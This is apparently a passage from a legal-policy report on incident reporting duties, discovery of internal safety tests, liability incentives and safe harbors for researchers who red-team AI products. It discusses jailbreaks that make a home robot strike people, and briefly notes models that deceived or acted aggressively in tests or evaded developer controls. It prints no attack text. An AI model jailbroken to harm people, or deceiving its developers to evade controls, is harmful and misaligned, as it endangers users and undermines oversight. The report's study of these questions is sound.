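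According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a maker must keep reporting after it stops supporting a product, but it need not report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026. It must report a flaw in another company's component only if someone has exploited that flaw in the maker's own product. So if attackers used a flaw in OpenAI's model against one brand of robot, the makers of other robots running the same model would not yet have to report it.

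Software that people use only through a web browser is generally outside the Act, so an attack on a chatbot's website would usually create no duty to report. A downloaded app is a product under the Act, and so is any remote software that its maker developed and that the app needs to work. An AI company might therefore have to report a jailbreak exploited through its phone app, even though the same model answers users on its website.

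### Danger or attack as the trigger

Because of these differences, a maker may have to report an incident under one law but not the other. If a hacker steals video from a home robot's camera, the Cyber Resilience Act probably requires a report, while the American consumer product rule probably does not, because the theft injures nobody. If an owner sets his own jailbroken robot on a neighbor, the attack is not active exploitation under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the maker might have to report it to the American Commission.

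For most software, it is defensible to require a report only after an attacker has exploited a weakness. Researchers find many flaws that nobody goes on to exploit, and a duty to report them all would give authorities a long list of unrepaired weaknesses that they mostly couldn't repair themselves. China, however, does require makers to report vulnerabilities before anyone has exploited them. Waiting for an attack suits robots less well. After the first attack on an internet router, an early warning can still protect most of the other owners, and the first victim may have lost only data. The first attack on a home robot could cripple someone, and the maker might have had a video of the same attack for six weeks without having to report it.

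From December 2027, a European maker that has reason to believe, from such a video or otherwise, that its product fails the Act's security requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. Subject to the maker's risk assessment, those requirements include having no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on the market. Under the draft guidance, a vulnerability can become known through a company's internal testing. A maker that finds a flaw in someone else's component will also have to tell whoever maintains it.

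The Act will therefore require a company to act on its test results but not to report them to a security authority. A test in March 2027 would come before even that requirement applies. The requirement also leaves some room for judgment, because the Act does not count a vulnerability as exploitable if attackers could exploit it only in a laboratory.

Anyone, including an outside researcher, may report a vulnerability voluntarily without taking on extra duties. But the official platform does not yet accept voluntary reports, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, updated on 15 October 2026. For now, a researcher would have to contact ENISA or a national response team directly.

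### Other laws that require reports

The General Product Safety Regulation, which took effect on 13 December 2024, is the European law closest to the American duty. Taylor Wessing's *New guidance on the General Product Safety Regulation* (2025) describes it as updating the older safety regime to take account of AI systems and connected devices. The European Commission's guidelines confirm that every business in the supply chain has duties under it. The other laws in the table below deal specifically with AI systems.

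| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | A consumer product that the maker has reason to believe is dangerous; an accident causing death or serious harm to health | Immediately for a dangerous product; without undue delay for an accident | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, such as a death or serious harm to health | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
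| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an appropriate authority such as the police |
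| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Only the General Product Safety Regulation is likely to require a report of the test on 1 March, and a more specific European safety law, such as the one on machinery, may apply instead. The AI laws mostly require a report only after something has gone wrong. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if no one has been injured. The law excludes deception that appears in a test designed to provoke it.

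Article 73 of the AI Act may have little effect for some time. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems to as late as August 2028.

### Who sees a report

Under the American regulation, the Commission's staff don't routinely release a report until they have made a preliminary decision about the hazard. A company can ask them to keep trade secrets and other commercial information confidential. After the preliminary decision, the staff no longer honor requests to conceal the company's name, the product or the nature of the alleged defect. The statute's requirement of consent or a formal step is stricter and overrides the regulation.

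The Commission ordinarily notifies a maker before publishing anything that identifies the maker. Congress cut the statutory notice period to 15 days in 2008, but the regulation still lists it as 30. The Commission can shorten the period if public safety requires it.

These rules protect a company's reputation and commercial secrets, but they do little to keep useful information from attackers. Telling the public which kind of sentence makes a robot violent might help someone commit a crime, unlike telling them that a kite conducts electricity. The full report also calls for test results, schematics and drawings if the company needs them to describe the defect. An American file on a jailbroken robot could therefore contain more about the attack than the first European notifications.

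In Europe, a manufacturer files its report through a single platform that ENISA runs. The report normally goes to ENISA and, at the same time, to the national computer security incident response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. A manufacturer with no such establishment reports to the team in its authorized representative's country or, if it has no representative, in its importer's country. The national team passes the report on to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold, and gives market surveillance authorities the information they need to enforce the Act.

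The national team can delay passing a report on, but it doesn't have to. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows a delay if sharing would do more harm than good and restrictions on handling the report would not solve the problem. At least one further condition must hold:

- The maker expects to have a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours. If it misses that deadline, the team must share the report.
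- The report contains enough information for someone to construct the attack.
- The other teams can protect people with only part of the report.
- The team learned of the vulnerability as a trusted intermediary in a coordinated disclosure.

A national team may also withhold reports from a counterpart if attackers have compromised that counterpart, or if the team has good reason to think it cannot keep the reports confidential. If attackers compromise the platform, the team can stop sharing through it until ENISA has restored its security.

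ENISA receives the full details from the start unless the maker states in its 72-hour notification that the known exploitation is confined to one country, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing would itself create an imminent high risk. If the maker states one of these grounds, ENISA receives only general information at first. The Act reserves this for "particularly exceptional circumstances", but many attacks come to light in a single country, so makers may be able to invoke the first ground fairly often.

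### The danger of a government store of weaknesses

Security experts objected to the European reporting duty in an open letter on 3 October 2023, while the Act was still a draft. The letter is the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements*. Senior figures at more than 50 organizations signed it, according to ITPro's *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"*.

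The signatories mainly argued that dozens of government agencies would share a live database of unrepaired software flaws. The agencies could not repair the flaws, and spies and criminals would have a strong reason to break into the database. The signatories pointed out that attackers had already stolen vulnerabilities from some of the world's best-protected government bodies. They also thought that withholding technical details would not help much, because a skilled person who knows that a vulnerability exists can often find it.

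The letter also warned that governments might use the reports for surveillance or attacks, and nothing in the draft prohibited this. It added that makers might become less willing to hear from researchers if each disclosure set off a round of notifications to governments. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs for security researchers, told ITPro that the field had spent ten years trying to remove such friction.

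The signatories wanted lawmakers to drop the duty or change it substantially. They proposed that makers report a vulnerability only after a fix became public, and within 72 hours of that point, that good-faith research be exempt, and that agencies be barred from using the reports for intelligence or attacks.

The final Act gave them part of what they asked for. Its recital on good-faith testing addresses the request about research, and HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the EU's Cyber Resilience Act* credits the company's own advocacy with helping to bring it about. The Act also requires strict, need-to-know handling of vulnerabilities that have no fix. In the draft that ITPro described, makers would have reported to ENISA, which would have passed the information to national agencies. Under the final Act, the national team that first receives a report controls most of the onward sharing.

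Makers must still report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, because lawmakers did not agree to let them wait for a fix. Cohen regrets this requirement in HackerOne's account of the adopted Act. The Act's reporting articles also do not forbid intelligence agencies to use what they learn from the reports.

The objection is weaker against the final Act than the letter's description of a vast database suggests. The mandatory reports concern vulnerabilities that at least one attacker is already using, so someone who stole the reports would not be the first attacker to know about them. The theft could still do a great deal of harm by letting many attackers use a vulnerability that only one had known about. In its delegated regulation, the Commission accepts that some reports could let people with limited skill construct an attack.

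An attacker who knows only the general nature of a conventional software flaw still has technical work to do. But a jailbreak can be a few sentences of ordinary language, so a general description may be most of what an attacker needs. A maker that reports one should therefore use the notification's option to mark the information as sensitive, since the national team must consider that when deciding whether to delay sharing it.

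## Whether a company's own safety research can be used against it

In the United States, an injured person's lawyers can usually obtain a company's safety research and show it to a jury. In the home-robot example, an engineer found on 1 March 2027 that a spoken command could make the company's robot strike someone. If the customer the robot hit in April sues, her lawyers will ask for the engineer's report, and the company will probably have to hand it over.

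### How a test report reaches a jury

Before a civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, discovery covers any unprivileged material relevant to a claim or defense, provided the effort is proportionate to the case. This includes an engineer's test log and a chat message in which a colleague calls the result alarming. State courts have similar rules.

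The company can't legally destroy the report once it expects a lawsuit. If it deletes an electronic file to keep it from the other side, and the file can't be replaced, Rule 37 lets the judge tell the jury to presume that the contents were unfavorable. The hearsay rule, which keeps many out-of-court statements from a jury, doesn't protect the company either, because federal courts treat an employee's statements about matters within the job as the employer's own when an opponent offers them in evidence.

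Companies sometimes hire testers through their lawyers, hoping to make the results privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects a request for legal advice but not the underlying facts, so the customer's lawyer could still ask the engineer what the robot did. A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. A law firm had directed the work, but the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without the prospect of litigation. Routine attack research on a product would probably be unprotected for the same reason.

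### What the report can prove

The engineer's report shows that the company had notice, meaning it knew of the danger before the accident. This helps the customer prove negligence and can also create a duty to warn people who already own the robot.

In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, said that a seller must warn customers after a sale if a reasonable seller would. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify owners who are probably unaware of the risk, whether they could act on a warning, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. Not every state imposes this duty. A company whose robots connect to a phone app would struggle to argue that it couldn't reach their owners, and it could tell them to keep the robot away from children without repeating the command. The developer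 of an open-weight model often doesn't know who has a copy.

The report matters most for punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Most states require something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a danger. This is hard to prove without showing that somebody at the company knew about the danger. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, but awards below that limit can still be very large.

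### Protection for repairs and self-criticism

American law partly protects a company that repairs its product after an accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the injured person can't use the repair to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company that fixed its robot after it hurt someone would come close to admitting fault.

The rule gives the company only partial protection. It doesn't cover a repair made before the accident, such as a fix that the company put into newer robots in March. If the company disputes that a repair was feasible, the victim can use a later repair to show that it was. Many federal courts apply the rule to the repair but not to the investigation that led to it, so a jury might read the test report without hearing about the fix. California's courts don't apply their version of the rule to strict liability claims.

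Companies have asked for a broader privilege covering self-criticism. The idea goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in Washington protected the minutes of meetings where hospital staff reviewed patient care. Courts have generally refused to extend this privilege to companies' safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured sailor wanted the minutes of safety meetings from before his accident, and a federal appeals court held that no such privilege protected them. The court thought disclosure was unlikely to stop companies from looking for hazards, because they have many reasons to look, including avoiding lawsuits.

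### Ford's crash tests

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981, is the classic example of a company's internal tests being used against it. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns.

Ford had crash-tested the design, and the fuel tank had failed at about 21 miles an hour. According to evidence at the trial, changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Harley Copp, a former executive who had been in charge of crash testing, testified that Ford's top management had gone ahead with production knowing the tank was vulnerable. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial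 judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced amount.

The appeals court relied on the crash tests as evidence that Ford knew of the danger, and on the low cost of a remedy as evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded that danger. The tests hurt Ford because it sold the car without acting on them. If Ford had spent the $15.30 on the remedy, the same reports would have helped it show that it had taken care. A company that finds a weakness it can't repair is in a more awkward position.

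### Meta's research on its users

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, hired social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affected people. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) describes how this research hurt the company in two trials in March 2026. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both, said the internal findings seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public.

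On 24 March a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children (PPC Land). In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to remedy a public nuisance (Gil, 2026, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*). The second jury, in Los Angeles, found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (ABA Journal, *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*). Half of that sum was punitive damages (SentiSense, *Meta's Court Debacles Raise Concerns Over AI R&D and Consumer Safety*).

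A larger trial opened in Oakland, California, in August, in which 29 states accused Meta of concealing its research findings. The court heard that young users were called "the best ones" in one internal document and teenagers "hooked" in another, according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal studies found young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta publicly admitted, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

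Meta settled in the trial's second week. It agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if other social media companies adopt comparable protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). It also agreed to let an independent auditor assess its new safety features (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC notes that the states had relied heavily on internal research and messages they obtained through discovery, and that the settlement still needed a court's approval. In October Meta settled with a teenager partway through another trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

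Much of the damage to Meta came from the gap between its findings and its public statements. If Meta had published the findings, New Mexico would have had a weaker case that the company misled consumers. Publishing them would have helped Meta less in Los Angeles, because a company can be negligent about a danger it has openly described.

A different New Mexico jury found in September that Facebook had misled the public about its investigations into apps that harvested users' data, according to Fortune's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for over 43 million violations* (2026). A company can therefore be penalized for what it says about an internal investigation, as well as for what the investigation finds. The $25 billion penalty also covered other misleading statements about privacy. Legal experts expect a court to reduce it, according to Olson's *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning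 to AI* (2026).

Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and critics dispute the legal theory behind it. Section 230, a provision of federal law, shields platforms from suits over what their users post, but the trial judge allowed the case because it concerned the platforms' design. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) objects that design can't be separated from content, since nobody would get addicted to an endless feed of videos of drying paint. If the appeals court agrees, Meta could win regardless of what its researchers found.

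AI companies have less reason to expect protection from Section 230. According to Olson, legal experts say the law doesn't cover AI models because the models create their own content. Olson expects records of internal warnings and testing to influence judges and juries in AI cases too.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A government agency can demand safety research before anybody has sued. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands, each more than 50 pages long, are for documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). The agency later planned to take testimony from senior executives and send demands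 to other AI organizations.

The FTC also asked for marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with their own records. Much of the harm to Meta's defense in its trials came from the same kind of comparison. The agency hasn't accused either company of breaking the law. But some of the incidents that led to public scrutiny involved unreleased models behaving deceptively or aggressively in tests, so a company could reasonably conclude that recording such behavior is legally risky.

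Keeping no records carries a risk too. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measured, tested and monitored the effects of their companion chatbots on children, according to SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025). A company that had never tested for these effects would have had to admit that to the FTC.

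### The European rules on evidence

Broad American-style discovery is unusual in continental Europe, but the European Union's new product liability directive introduces a narrower version. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) explains it for companies. An injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the maker to present complicated material in an understandable form, and it can restrict who sees trade secrets.

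The customer with the bruised arm would therefore need to do more than say that the robot hit her. A video of the incident, or a published study of the same model obeying similar commands, might be enough. She could then ask for the company's tests of spoken commands, though probably not for all of its safety team's documents.

If the company fails to comply with a disclosure order, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but it would have to prove that its product was safe while withholding evidence about its safety. Michot and Kristensen point out that the directive doesn't define what counts as evidence or as a failure to disclose, so practice may differ between countries. A court could reasonably apply the presumption to a company that deleted its test results, but applying it to a company that never ran the test would be harder to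 justify.

The directive's defense for undiscoverable defects does more to discourage ignorance, since a maker can't rely on it merely by not knowing about a defect and so gains nothing under it by refusing to test. If the maker still controls the product through software updates, knowledge that becomes accessible after the sale counts too. An internal test that found the defect would almost certainly defeat the defense, though, by showing that discovery was possible.

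### Does liability punish looking?

Critics of these rules argue that liability penalizes companies for testing their products. Testing creates evidence of a product's dangers, which lawyers can obtain and use to win larger awards. A company that never tested has no such evidence, so it pays less for the same accident. Companies that want to keep their costs down will therefore test less than the public would want.

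The first two steps are largely right, as Ford's case shows, although evidence of careful testing can also help a company defend itself. The third step is weaker. A company that runs no tests still receives complaints, and outside researchers may publish what it didn't look for. Courts can also treat the failure to test as negligent. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court ruled that a manufacturer must test its products and that the law treats it as knowing what an expert in its field knows. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also imputes knowledge to companies, but its rule governs reports to the Commission, not awards of punitive damages.

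A company can still face lower damages if it hasn't tested its product. Failing to test usually looks like carelessness, for which a court awards compensation. But selling a product after a test reveals a danger can look like conscious disregard, for which a court may add punitive damages.

There is less evidence for the last step, that companies respond by testing less. According to Tech Defused, Boland said Meta's research teams once worked with relative freedom and no longer seem to. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* reports that since the former employee Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's research in 2021, concern has grown that companies may cut sensitive research or restrict access to it. Both accounts are consistent with the argument, but fear of leaks or bad publicity could have produced the same result, as could ordinary cost-cutting.

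The best numbers come from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered high-stakes topics such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, or errors that could lead to lawsuits. The paper suggests that companies have economic reasons not to study or publicize findings that could hurt their products.

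Liability is a plausible explanation, but it can't explain much of the gap, which is nearly as wide at the universities. They managed only 6%, and they don't sell the products. Another cause, according to Strauss and colleagues, is that outsiders can't get the data they would need. The study also counts published papers, so it can't distinguish a company that doesn't do the research from one that does it but doesn't publish it.

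### When looking costs more than ignorance

An invented example shows when the argument works. Testing a product costs $1 million. There is a 20% chance that the product has a weakness, which would cost $5 million to repair. If the company doesn't repair it, there is a 30% chance that it causes $50 million in damages, which the court triples to $150 million if the company knew about the weakness.

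| What the company does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 20% × 30% × 50 | 3 |
| Looks, and repairs any weakness | 1 + 20% × 5 | 2 |
| Looks, can't repair, and keeps selling | 1 + 20% × 30% × 150 | 10 |
| Doesn't look, but the court treats ignorance as knowledge | 20% × 30% × 150 | 9 |

A company that is sure it can repair whatever it finds should look for weaknesses, because looking costs it 2 and not looking costs it 3, and the tripled damages never apply to it. If it is sure that it can't repair a weakness and will go on selling, looking costs more than three times as much as not looking. The deterrent to looking is therefore strongest for weaknesses that can't be repaired, which include some weaknesses in AI models.

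A company usually doesn't know in advance whether it will be able to fix the flaws it finds. With these figures, looking for flaws would be cheaper than not looking only if the company were at least about 88% confident that it could fix them. If courts treated not knowing about a flaw the same as knowing about it, 13% confidence would be enough.

The result is different in Europe, because the directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages. Without the tripling, a company that tests its product and doesn't repair the defect pays 4 instead of 10. This exceeds the 3 it would pay without testing only by the price of the test. In practice, the difference would be somewhat larger if the test report also made it easier for victims to win.

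The example assumes that victims recover all their losses. If only half the damages ever reach a court, not looking costs the company 1.5, which is less than the 2 it costs to look and repair, so it has no financial reason to find even the weaknesses it could fix. This happens because the company doesn't pay for all the harm it does, not because of the extra punishment for knowledge. Protecting its test reports from lawyers would probably mean it pays for even less of that harm.

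### Withdrawing the product

A company that can't repair a product can stop selling it. In the example, if the company keeps selling the product after finding the weakness, it has a 30% chance of paying 150, which is an expected cost of 45. Withdrawing the product would save money if it cost less than 45.

When deciding whether to test, the company instead compares the expected costs of testing and not testing. If withdrawal would cost 30, testing has an expected cost of 7, which is 1 for the test plus 6 for the 20% chance of having to withdraw the product. Not testing costs 3. The company prefers not to test because it would withdraw the product if it knew about the weakness. If the court treated a company that hadn't tested as if it had known about the weakness, not testing would cost 9 and the company would test.

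It's unclear whether the public should want this withdrawal, since the company would give up 30 to prevent an expected 15 in harm, and customers would lose a product they liked. But the same test might let owners protect themselves or prompt other robot makers to check their own products, and the company has no financial reason to count those benefits.

Stopping sales also does nothing about the robots that people already own. The company would have to recall them or warn their owners, or perhaps switch off spoken commands through an update, which could be much cheaper than giving up the product. A developer can shut down a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers, but can't withdraw one whose weights it has released. Developers that release weights therefore have the most to gain from testing beforehand.

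### Possible remedies

One remedy is to require companies to test. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to do and document adversarial testing. In the example, the penalty for not testing would have to exceed 7 to make a company look for a weakness it expected to be unable to fix. The main objection is that a company can obey such a rule by testing badly. It knows its product better than any official does, so it can choose attacks that are likely to fail. A list of tests fixed by law would limit that choice but would soon be out of date. Outside testing reduces the problem, because a company is less likely to test badly if a university may soon publish a better test.

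Congress or a state legislature could instead keep safety research out of court. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can send reports on medical errors to specialist safety organizations, and courts generally can't order anyone to disclose those reports. Aviation has more limited protection. Pilots and others report incidents to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use the reports to punish them unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. Strauss and colleagues think that AI companies will probably need some protection from liability before they give outside researchers access to data on how people use their products.

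This protection could, however, hide the evidence victims need. The states suing Meta would have had a much weaker case without its internal research. The comparison with hospitals is also imperfect, because their protection doesn't cover a patient's medical record. An injured patient can still find out what the doctors did, but someone injured by a robot may have no equivalent. The company's tests may be the only good record of how the robot responds to a dangerous command, and if the law protected them, the victim might have to pay an expert to repeat them. A privilege that covered engineers' opinions but not test results would be easier to defend, though it would do less to reassure companies.

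A third approach would reward companies for reporting promptly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's staff already look favorably on prompt reports, but that doesn't stop a jury from awarding punitive damages. In October 2026 the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must immediately report and remedy incidents, according to Curi. A duty to report doesn't protect a company from punitive damages either. A statute could rule them out for a company that tested its product, reported the result on time and warned its customers.

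On its own, this would reduce the cost of testing and failing to repair from 10 to 4, if the reporting and warnings cost nothing, which is still slightly more than the 3 for not testing. It works much better if courts also treat a company that did not test as if it had known what testing would reveal. Not testing would then cost 9, so the company would do better to test even if it expected to be unable to repair what it found. Testing and repairing would still cost the least, at 2.

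The main objection to this credit is that it makes selling a dangerous product cheaper. Under the threat of tripled damages, the company in the example would withdraw an unrepairable product if withdrawal cost less than 45, but with the credit it would do so only if withdrawal cost less than 15. The lower threshold is defensible if compensation covers the harm, but money is a poor remedy for a crippling injury, and some victims never sue. A legislature that offered the credit would therefore need to let a regulator stop sales, and to end the credit for any company that kept selling after such an order.

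## What protects an outside researcher who tests an AI product

Outsiders can check a company's own tests only if they may lawfully test the product themselves. Product safety law places its duties on makers and barely addresses outside researchers. If a researcher buys a home robot and finds that a spoken command makes it strike people, product safety law does not require her to report the result and does not protect her for having found it. Computer law can also make the test itself unlawful.

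An outside researcher's risk depends on which part of the product she attacks. She owns the robot, but the language model that interprets her commands may run on someone else's servers.

### Unauthorized access

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access one has. Violations can be crimes, and a company that loses at least $5,000 within a year can also sue. The researcher can authorize her own examination of her robot's computer. She needs the developer's authorization to access its servers, and terms of service that forbid jailbreaking might seem to deny her that.

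The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money, which his department's rules prohibited. The Court held that he hadn't violated the Act, because he was entitled to see the records, whatever his reason for looking. By the same reasoning, a researcher with a valid account doesn't violate the Act merely by using a chatbot for a purpose that its terms forbid. But the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a system off limits, and it's unclear whether a safeguard that refuses a request counts as a barrier to access.

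*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers could sue researchers under the Act, though it accepts that how the Act applies to attacks on AI models is complicated. Robey, who led the robot dog study, is a co-author. The paper points out that OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking when it tried to get the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed. OpenAI was defending itself, so the accusation shows that a developer may call such testing hacking, but not that a court would agree.

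In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research fits some AI research better than the rest. A command that makes a robot hit someone looks like a security flaw, but a chatbot's racial bias probably doesn't. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI. The policy also restrains only federal prosecutors,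 so states can still enforce their own computer crime laws and companies can still sue.

### The copyright rule on digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software can be copyrighted, so the rule can apply to somebody who bypasses a software lock on a robot she owns. Every three years the Librarian of Congress adopts temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption covers good-faith security research, and a researcher looking for security flaws in her own robot could probably rely on it.

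Before the 2024 decision, a petitioner asked for a separate exemption from the DMCA's ban on circumventing copyright protection systems, to cover research on bias in generative AI. Supporters widened the request to cover research on "trustworthiness" in general, including harmful outputs. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, backed an AI exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Register of Copyrights recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in the U.S. Copyright Office's final rule, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024).

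Her reasons, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), were more favorable to researchers than the result. She thought their use of the software was probably lawful under copyright law. She refused the exemption mainly because section 1201 probably doesn't prohibit what they do, and she went through the obstacles they had described:

- A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is still using valid credentials. Most federal trial courts that have considered the point don't treat that as circumvention, though hacking the login system could be.
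- A limit on how many requests a user can send requires the user to wait. It doesn't work like a lock, which requires a key.
- A jailbreak prompt goes through the system like any other prompt. It may defeat the purpose of the safeguards, but it doesn't appear to disable or bypass them in the sense the statute requires.

The Register of Copyrights also thought an exemption wouldn't remove the main practical obstacle, because a company that runs a closed service can shut a researcher out even if copyright law allows the research. Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, said the refusal wasn't a statement about the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

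If a company sued a researcher over a jailbreak prompt, the researcher could cite this analysis in defense, but a court might disagree with it. The Register said several times that the evidence before her was thin, and she confined her analysis to models that people use over the internet. She added that she was finding the conduct outside section 1201, not approving it.

In the current rulemaking, the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which now needs a full review (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The renewals would include the exemption for good-faith security research (Gayed, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, 2026) and would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The first comments on ten classes of new or contested exemptions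 are due on 7 December 2026.

### Terms of service and account bans

A company can ban a researcher without going to court. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many of the tests researchers use to find weaknesses. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most.

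The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it describes the case of an artist who reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such bans can cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and a company may also block the researcher's credit card and email address. Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

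Longpre and colleagues report that fear of losing access leads researchers to choose milder topics or to share their findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and with their colleagues. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people whom the risk deterred altogether, so it could understate the problem. But much of the research they knew of was on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, so the threat of a ban clearly didn't stop everyone.

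Researchers can avoid bans by testing an open-weight model on their own machines, which is one reason so many of them studied Meta's Llama models. But this doesn't help anyone who wants to know how a closed product behaves. And if a home robot depends on the developer's servers, a ban could stop it from interpreting its owner's instructions.

### What a safe harbor is

A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of access if they meet its conditions. The term covers four different things.

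| Kind | Who gives it | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | The company that owns the system | A civil suit by that company | Account bans, prosecution, suits by anyone else |
| Promise not to suspend access | The company that runs the service | Loss of the account because of the research | Any kind of legal action |
| Prosecution policy | A prosecuting authority | Charges by its own prosecutors, while the policy lasts | Civil suits, charges by other authorities |
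| Statutory defense | A legislature | Liability for the acts named in the statute | Other claims, liability in other countries |

A researcher may need more than one of these protections. A company that promises not to sue her could still close her account, which would keep her from finishing her study.

### The 2024 proposal

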